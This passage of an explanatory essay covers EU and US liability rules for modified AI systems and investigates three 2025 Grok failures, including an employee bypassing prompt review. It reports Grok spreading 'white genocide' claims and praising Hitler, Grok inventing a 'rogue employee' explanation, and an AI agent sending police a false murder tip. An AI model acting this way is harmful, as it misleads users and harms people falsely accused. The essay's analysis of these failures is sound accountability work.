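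The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, but the Act sets no deadline for either. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the Commission's plans. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The July amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law, but none for these two.

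### How a company becomes the legal provider

Article 25, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, lists three ways in which a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that another company originally supplied:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

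If the retailer adds video analysis to the ranking tool, it could become the provider and take on all the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. The vendor would then no longer be the provider of that system. In the third case, a prompt can be enough to make a company the provider. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general chat system and uses a prompt template to rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model.

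The original provider still has to help the new one. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a buyer should read the vendor's terms before adapting a general assistant for recruitment.

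Schnurr notes that the new provider does not seem to have a direct duty to tell the old one about the change. The retailer could therefore become the legal provider without the vendor knowing, while the vendor continued to send automatic updates. It is also unclear how far vendors have to monitor what customers do with their systems.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this requirement covers suppliers as well as the operators of high-risk systems.

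Article 25 does not expressly require suppliers to announce updates, so the provider should include a notice clause in its agreement with them. Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model, so a free package such as postmark-mcp would probably not need one. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk modifications still owes help as a supplier.

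### Changes to general-purpose models

Different rules apply to the underlying model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not settle who is responsible when another company modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

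Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as quite high, with few modifications expected to reach it. A company whose modification does reach it is responsible only for that modification. Editing a prompt or connecting a tool involves no training, so neither can make the retailer the provider of the model, but either might make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system.

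The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing these risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking that it is adequate. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks while senior executives manage them. Signatories must also give the people responsible adequate resources. These commitments are more specific than the Act, but they cover the model provider's staff and not the retailer's developers or platform team.

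### Duties inside the provider and the deployer

The European Commission's text of Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written quality management system. This must include procedures for managing modifications and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The retailer's responsibility table would be a good start. But the Act does not specify who must approve a prompt edit or require the approver to be someone other than the developer. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements if they still protect people to the required level. The German engineering association VDE describes a draft European standard, prEN 18286, that would make top management responsible and require companies to define roles throughout the organisation.

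Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, as published by the European Commission. They must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report any serious incident immediately and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

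The duty to suspend use falls on the deployer as a company. The Act does not specify whether a night-shift analyst may do so, so the retailer would still need its rule that anyone on duty can halt a system. Monitoring also depends on how good the instructions are. If they do not cover how HR staff record applicants' qualifications, a change to that procedure could make the rankings misleading without anyone noticing.

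After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's text of Article 72 requires this monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. In the hospital example, this gives each vendor a reason to study the combined effect of the systems, but a vendor may need data that only the hospital or another vendor holds. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the duties start for Annex III systems.

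### Liability for injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation rather than approval, covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, whether standalone or part of something else, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective. Liability is strict, so injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

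Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the damage the Directive covers: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, as well as purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination. An applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly rejects therefore has no claim under the Directive, although the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, may help the applicant. A customer burned by the oven may have a claim under the Directive, although the oven's assistant is probably not high-risk.

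The manufacturer can still be liable after the sale. Under the old rules, it could often avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market. It can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it, the Directive treats that company as a manufacturer. According to Gibson Dunn, that company is liable only for defects that result from its modification. An update can also bring an older product under the new rules.

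These rules make good records more valuable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company that cannot show which prompt was running on the day of an accident will struggle to rebut these presumptions. Injured people generally have up to ten years after a product goes on the market to claim, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear, so the six months of logs that the AI Act requires deployers to keep would be far too little.

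Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. If several are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. Contracts can still affect how the companies later divide the cost among themselves.

EU countries have to pass national laws implementing the Directive by 9 December 2026. In March, Gibson Dunn reported that only Germany and the Netherlands had published proposals, and that both followed the Directive closely. A directive generally does not bind private companies by itself, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on older national law, which courts interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

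### Three changes under both laws

Suppose the high-risk duties already apply and the retailer bought the ranking tool from a vendor. The retailer also sells ovens from an outside manufacturer, and changes the ovens' assistant before selling them.

| Change | Ranking tool, under the AI Act | Oven, under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The retailer tells the tool to favour applicants who live nearby. It becomes the provider if the edit is substantial. | The retailer tells the assistant to suggest hotter settings. It is liable as a manufacturer if the edit is substantial and outside the manufacturer's control. |
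| New tool | The retailer adds video analysis. This is probably substantial if the vendor's assessment did not cover it. | The retailer lets the assistant start the oven remotely. This creates a new hazard, so it is probably substantial. |
| Supplier's silent update | The model provider replaces the model. The vendor has to assess the change, and the retailer has to keep monitoring. | The oven's manufacturer is liable if the update was within its control. A supplier whose faulty component caused the defect may be liable too. |

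The prompt edits are the hardest to classify. Favouring nearby applicants could disadvantage some ethnic groups, which would affect compliance if it made the rankings less accurate or more biased. The retailer cannot tell without testing, and the vendor may have anticipated such an edit by offering a setting for it. Under the Blue Guide, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and alters the hazard or increases the risk. Hotter settings for the oven could meet that test.

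The meaning of "control" may also be disputed. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can have control over another company's change if it authorised or consented to that change. The oven's manufacturer may therefore share liability for the retailer's edit if it invites shops to customise the assistant. If it lets the model update automatically, it has arguably consented to updates it has not seen.

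Article 25 of the AI Act covers any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, it could make a model provider that silently updates its model the legal provider of the ranking tool and of every other high-risk application the update affects. It seems more sensible for the vendor to remain responsible, since it chose the model and knows what the tool is for. But until the Commission publishes its guidelines or a court decides, a vendor should not assume it is excused because its supplier did not disclose the update.

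### Liability in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules on substantial modification. Whether a company is liable for harm after a change often depends on negligence, which is mainly state law. The injured person generally has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and caused the harm through that failure. An employer is usually also liable for employees' carelessness in the course of their work, so a customer can sue the company rather than the developer who edited a prompt.

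Under a well-known test of reasonable care from the American judge Learned Hand, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a full review of the oven's new prompt costs $3,000 and reduces the chance of a $500,000 fire from 2% to 1%. The review reduces the expected loss by $5,000, so skipping it would be negligent. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but they can ask what the company knew and what a check would have cost. If the company ignored its own review rule, that can be evidence of carelessness, but it does not settle the case.

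Consumer protection law covers other failures. The Federal Trade Commission, a US government agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. If the retailer's website promises that a person reviews every refused refund, and a prompt edit ends those reviews, the promise becomes misleading. The retailer could be liable even if the developer did not know about the promise and nobody intended to deceive customers. The approved baseline should therefore include public statements about how the system works.

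Under strict liability, the retailer would owe the full $500,000 for a fire even if it had carried out the $3,000 review, whereas under negligence it would probably owe nothing. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this with the rule in many places that the owner of a dangerous animal such as a tiger is responsible for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. He reports growing interest in applying strict liability to AI companies after several incidents with AI agents. One of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

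The case for strict liability is strongest where outsiders cannot see what the company did. An injured customer may never learn which prompt was in use or how poorly it was tested, and under strict liability the customer does not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for precautions that a court would not know to ask about. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer knows far more about its systems than a judge does.

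Kahn's article also raises the possibility that strict liability would not work, and could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The publisher of an open model cannot recall every copy or control how people adapt it, so unlimited liability might stop it from publishing. A model provider that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run their applications itself. A very large loss could exceed what a company can pay, which would weaken its incentive to prevent the loss.

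When a system is changed after approval, each company's incentive to prevent accidents depends largely on which one is strictly liable. If the model provider paid for every accident, the retailer would have less reason to test its own prompt edits. The provider, in turn, would have less reason to fix a weakness exposed by an edit if only the company that made the last change paid. The EU avoids some of this by making a company that substantially modifies a product liable for defects its change causes, while the manufacturer remains liable for defects within its own control. That seems better than making the model provider liable for everything, although courts must still decide which defect caused the harm.

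### Why the law names companies and not teams

There are good reasons to hold a company responsible instead of one of its teams. A customer burned by an oven cannot know whether a developer or a platform engineer changed the oven's assistant, and probably neither of them could pay the compensation, but the company can. The company also sets the budgets and deadlines that determine whether anybody has time to test.

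A fixed division would also suit few companies. In a start-up, one person may write the prompt, run the servers and read the alerts, while a bank may have hundreds of people doing each job. Article 17 therefore lets providers adapt their arrangements to their size, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources for human oversight. The Act comes closest to naming individuals when it requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require those people to approve changes.

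As a result, a company can be clearly liable while nobody inside it has the job of noticing a change. This is why Thompson objected to holding only an organisation responsible. The accountability framework required by Article 17 partly addresses this, because an authority can ask to see it and check whether the company has assigned anyone to manage modifications. That requirement applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so the retailer has to name an owner for its refund assistant on its own initiative.

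## Working out who was at fault after a failure

When a company has to answer for a failure, someone inside it still has to work out who, if anyone, was at fault. Investigators often look first at whoever made the last change, because they can find that person's name in the version history within minutes. A fair investigation takes longer and may find someone else at fault, as three failures of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 illustrate.

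### A procedure in six steps

1. Recover the approved baseline, with its assumptions. If nobody kept a record, rebuild it from version history and mark it as a reconstruction.
2. Compare it with what was running at the time of the failure, including any text that other software added to the prompt.
3. Show that the change caused the failure. Replay the conversations that went wrong with and without the change, or remove the changed lines one at a time.
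4. Name the control that should have caught the change, and that control's owner. If there was no such control, the owner is whoever had the job of deciding which controls the system needed.
5. Ask whether that owner had the knowledge, authority and means to prevent the failure.
6. Decide separately what to repair, whether to discipline anyone and whom to compensate.

Investigators are most likely to go wrong at the third step. Because a model's answers vary, one clean replay proves little. If a bad reply appears in one run in ten, five reruns will all be clean about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if nobody has fixed anything. With 30 reruns, that falls to about 4%.

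Removing lines from the changed prompt, which engineers call ablation, can also mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause the failure, removing one won't stop it, so that line seems to have played no part. If the failure needs both lines, removing either one stops it, so each seems to be the sole cause. Investigators should therefore also add each suspect line alone to the approved prompt. For two changes, this makes four combinations to test: neither, each alone, and both.

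The last step involves three separate decisions because repair, discipline and compensation depend on different things. A weakness needs repair even if nobody was careless. Discipline should depend on what a person knew and did, not on how much money the company lost. Compensation depends on who suffered harm and what the law or a contract gives them.

### February: an edit without a second opinion

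In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI. The company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

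Outsiders established that the line was in the prompt, but not who had put it there or why. VentureBeat describes criticism that xAI seemed to be managing its founder's reputation, but even if the edit benefited him, that doesn't prove he ordered it.

The first three steps are easy here, since the line instructed Grok to do exactly what users complained about. The missing control was a second person's approval before a prompt went live. Babuschkin's account suggests that xAI either had no such rule or let employees skip it, and he did not name anyone responsible for the rule. He blamed the employee's unfamiliarity with the company, but new employees most need a colleague to check their work. He also said that the system was working as it should, but it worked only in that people outside the company read the prompt and complained after it was live.

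### May: a bypassed review

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Platformer cited one such reply to a user who had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

VentureBeat reproduces the statement that xAI then published. It attributes the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's code review for prompts. xAI made three promises:

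- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code;
- to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automatic systems missed.

Anyone on X could see the strange replies, but outsiders learned little about their cause. xAI did not name the person, publish the exact change or explain how it had passed the review. Many people suspected Musk because of the early hour, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* recounts, but the timing is not evidence of who made the change. When users asked, Grok's replies blamed a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence either, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without access to the company's edit history.

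Grok also questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) considers this a possible side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", though the text of that instruction came from Grok itself. xAI could have settled whether the edit was the cause by replaying the Holocaust questions with and without it and publishing the results.

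Unlike in February, there was clearly a control to bypass in May, the code review. The Conversation's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* treats the episode as deliberate abuse of techniques that developers use to keep AI from causing harm. If that is right, the person who made the change was far more at fault than the employee in February, who by Babuschkin's account meant well, but xAI's statement doesn't give a motive.

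### July: the return of old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted other antisemitic replies, and called itself "MechaHitler". Several days later, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. The update had unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause.

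xAI's staff removed lines and ran experiments to find out which instructions mattered. They identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines could make Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. Staff deleted the old instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

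This is much better evidence than xAI offered in May. It is still incomplete, because xAI did not publish how many replays it ran, how often the bad replies appeared, or whether any of the three lines alone was enough to cause them.

Outsiders also knew that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and linked them to new instructions telling it to assume some media information was biased.

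| Time (Pacific) | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 weekend | xAI deliberately edits the public prompt | Outsiders read the published text |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | The code update brings back the old instructions | xAI's statement |
| July 8, 7:53 a.m. | An article describes the shift to the right | Fortune's time stamp |
| July 8, morning | Staff notice bad replies and start to investigate | xAI's statement |
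| July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches Grok off on X, 16 hours after the update | xAI's statement |

The prompt therefore changed twice within a few days, once on purpose and once, by xAI's account, by accident. After the failure, people noticed that xAI had also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt. xAI's technical explanation covers only the old instructions. Testing the prompt with neither change, with each change alone, and with both would have shown whether the deliberate edit contributed, but xAI published no such comparison.

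Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted public line. He spoke before xAI gave its detailed explanation, so his doubt did not extend to the old instructions. The historian Angus Johnston, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some Nazi references appeared without any prompting. An instruction to copy a thread's tone cannot fully explain those replies, though the other two lines might.

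The New York Times ran its own replay, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that deliberate prompt edits changed the political leaning of Grok's answers, but it doesn't show that they produced the praise of Hitler, because the test didn't measure extremist replies.

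xAI soon found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a statement quoted by Willison. An investigator who reran the July conversations a week later could therefore have got the same word from these search results instead of from the original cause. Replays of a system that searches the web should use search results saved on the day of the failure.

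It is also unclear which control failed. xAI says it tests changes to Grok before release, and that for a new model this includes testing the prompt and tools against the range of people who use X. It doesn't say whether the July update went through any of these tests. If it didn't, whoever decided that such an update could skip them is at fault. If it was tested, the tests were too weak, and the person responsible for them has to explain why nobody looked at the complete prompt the model received.

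### The person who made the change and the people who left the route open

Judging by xAI's own accounts, the three people who made the changes were not equally at fault. The employee in February should have asked a colleague, but may not have broken any rule. The person in May bypassed a review meant to prevent such changes. The engineer behind the July update may not have known that old instructions were still in the code, and seems the least to blame unless they ignored a warning or skipped a required test.

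The people who ran the release process also became more blameworthy over the same months. In February they could perhaps say they hadn't foreseen the problem, though requiring two people to approve a prompt is not unusual. By May they knew that one employee could change what a public chatbot told its users. By July they had seen unapproved instructions reach Grok twice, so they had good reason to look for every way text could enter the prompt, including through old code.

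In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompt and to stop employees from changing it without review. In July, publishing the prompt could not have exposed lines that other software added later, unless xAI also published the assembled text. The promise about review did not strictly cover a code update, but users would reasonably have understood it to mean that nobody could change Grok's instructions unchecked. A narrow reading would defeat the promise's purpose.

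The promise of a round-the-clock monitoring team is the most relevant. The update went live at 11 p.m., when such a team is most useful. xAI's July statement mentions monitoring by technical staff but not the new team. Staff noticed the bad replies in the morning but didn't switch Grok off until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Anyone on duty with the authority to halt Grok could have stopped it first and investigated afterwards.

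Most of xAI's extra responsibility in July came from what it had learned in February and May, which it would have known without promising any improvements. Its promises added a smaller amount, because they showed that xAI considered the precautions feasible and they gave the public a reason to trust Grok. How much they added depends on whether xAI had carried them out by July, which outsiders don't know. It could be argued that companies would stop promising improvements if doing so led to harsher judgment, but that objection applies only to the smaller amount.

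A lawsuit may reveal more about who made which decisions inside xAI. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directions to introduce safety testing. Bellan (2026), in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, adds that Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's biases after the July failure and lost his job just before he was due to present his findings. These are one side's allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to either outlet. The allegations also concern safety at xAI in general, not the July update. If a court found them true, more of the blame would fall on a senior leader who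 could have required tests and refused to.

### The case for blameless reviews

Many software companies would object to any procedure for assigning fault. They write blameless postmortems, which are reviews of an incident and its causes. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large systems reliable, gives the standard definition. The review must identify what contributed to the incident "without indicting any individual or team for bad or inappropriate behavior". The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where hiding a mistake can kill people.

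In 2012, John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for blameless postmortems, which review a failure without punishing the people involved. According to his account in matkosoric's *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway*, when a company punishes or shames an engineer who contributed to a failure, engineers stop trusting managers and keep quiet about what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work is done, weaknesses stay hidden, and further errors become more likely.

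*Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* quotes Allspaw's description of a "just culture", which tries to balance safety and accountability by studying the situation people were in and how they made their decisions. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability" and traces it to Allspaw and to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote *Just Culture* and *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. In practice, the engineer who made the mistake is expected to give colleagues a full account of it and help prevent the next one.

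The argument for blameless reviews applies well to prompt changes. Only the developer of the retailer's version 13 knows that they relied on the $50 limit. If they expect to lose their job, they may not mention it, and the retailer may never learn that its two teams had worked from conflicting assumptions. However, the evidence for blameless reviews is mostly practical experience. Google reports that these reviews make its systems more reliable, but it was also making many other reliability improvements.

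### How senior people can escape

Blameless reviews began as a way to protect engineers from their managers, but they can also protect managers from blame. Reviewers who assume that everybody did the right thing with the information they had cannot conclude that an executive knew about a weakness and chose not to pay for the repair. They will probably write that "the review process had a gap", the kind of phrase that Thompson criticised in the official report on the September 11 attacks. They may also report to the executive whose decision they ought to examine.

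Assuming good intentions also fails when someone has acted in bad faith. If the person behind Grok's May edit meant to spread propaganda, reviewers who assumed good intentions would focus on better training when they should look at access rights.

People who try not to blame individuals for a failure tend to blame someone anyway. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* recalls the familiar story of an intern who accidentally deletes a company's live database. Readers usually say the fault lies in a system that let an intern do this, and then direct much of the blame at the chief technology officer. The essay calls this ironic, but it may also be fair if the officer knew about the danger and had the power and money to remove it.

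After xAI's February incident, by contrast, a co-founder publicly pointed to a single employee's background while describing the company's system as sound. A blameless review would have protected that employee from blame, and it might have protected the owner of the release process just as much.

### Protecting reports and naming an owner

A review can keep most of the benefits of blamelessness if it treats what people did in the moment differently from what they decided about controls. The retailer could adopt these rules before its next incident:

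- Staff who promptly give an honest account do not face discipline for an honest mistake. The protection does not cover lying, sabotage or knowingly bypassing a control.
- The report refers to the people who made or missed a change by role, such as "a developer".
- The report names the accountable owner, and the owner of each control that failed. It lists what they had been told, when, and what they decided.
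- Somebody who does not report to the accountable owner leads the review. If an executive's decision is in question, the reviewer reports to the board.
- Anyone considering discipline starts a separate inquiry and relies on logs and other records, not on what staff volunteered in the review.

Even if the report clears the named owner of fault, it assigns them the repairs, with deadlines, and they must answer for any that aren't made. Fewer people need protection at the owner's level, because a decision to postpone a control is usually documented in emails and budgets, while a developer's reasoning may never have been written down.

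If xAI had followed these rules in May, its report would have left out the name of a well-meaning employee but included who ran prompt reviews and what that person had done since February. Outsiders could then have better judged the July failure. DiResta, writing about the May incident, wanted companies to keep audit trails of a chatbot's output and to disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to news or an executive's decision. Such disclosure would help with the decisions most likely to escape an internal review.

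The retailer should explain the limits of this protection to staff. It can promise not to use an honest account to discipline them, but a court could still order it to hand over the review.

### The refund losses under two sets of facts

The first three steps give the same result however the retailer was organised. Replaying ten staged false claims with each prompt under each limit shows that version 13 caused the wrong payments and that the $500 limit made each one ten times as large, but who was at fault depends on the remaining facts.

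Suppose first that the retailer had only its closed ticket. Nobody had told the developer or the platform team which changes needed a review, or asked them to tell each other what they changed. Security operations had no alert for unconfirmed refunds. The head of customer service had signed as accountable owner, could hold back any release and had the time to do so. He or she knew that developers edited the prompt most weeks, but had never asked to be told about the edits or set any rules for them. An accountant noticed the losses after ten days, when they had reached about $20,000.

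Now suppose the retailer had the baseline record, the responsibility table and the alerts. The platform team's $500 limit passed a full review, on the written assumption that doubtful cases went to staff. The developer knew that version 13 needed a full review too but, as complaints increased, released it on Friday afternoon using an emergency login meant for rollbacks. At 3 a.m. on Saturday, after two wrong refunds, the analyst on duty received an alert showing the differences from the baseline. The analyst had permission to roll back, but acknowledged the alert and left it for the developers, who stopped the assistant at 9 a.m. on Monday. The two refunds before the alert cost $1,000, and the next 54 hours cost about $4,500, at $2,000 a day.

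| | No rule for changes | A rule that the developer bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Slightly at fault for relying on a limit without asking whether it would stay | Mainly at fault, for knowingly avoiding the review |
| Platform team | Slightly at fault for raising a money limit tenfold without asking what depended on it | Not at fault for the limit, but has to fix the emergency login |
| Security operations | Not at fault, because it had no alert and no duty to watch refunds | At fault for much of the $4,500 lost after the alert |
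| Accountable owner | Mainly at fault, for leaving known edits without any rule | Not at fault, but still has to explain the loss and see the repairs through |

One more fact could change some of these entries. The emergency login could publish any version of the prompt, when it should have accepted only approved ones. If nobody had noticed this, it is a weakness to repair. If an engineer had reported it in the spring and the platform team had done nothing, the team would share the fault, much as the people who ran xAI's releases had less excuse after each incident. If forty other alerts had arrived that night, the analyst would deserve less blame. In the first case, if the head of customer service had asked for the power to hold back releases and the chief executive had refused, most of the owner's fault would pass to the chief executive.

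The retailer can then make the three final decisions. If there was no rule, it should write one, set up the alert and take no action against the developer or the platform team. The owner's manager should deal with the owner's neglect. If the developer bypassed a rule, the retailer should restrict the emergency login and rehearse night-time rollbacks. It also has grounds to discipline the developer for the bypass, and would have even if no dishonest customer had written in that weekend. A lighter penalty would be sensible if the developer had reported the bypass on Friday evening, because people who regret a shortcut should have a reason to admit it. In either case, no customer lost anything, and the retailer bears the loss, less whatever it can recover from the people who claimed refunds for goods they never sent back.
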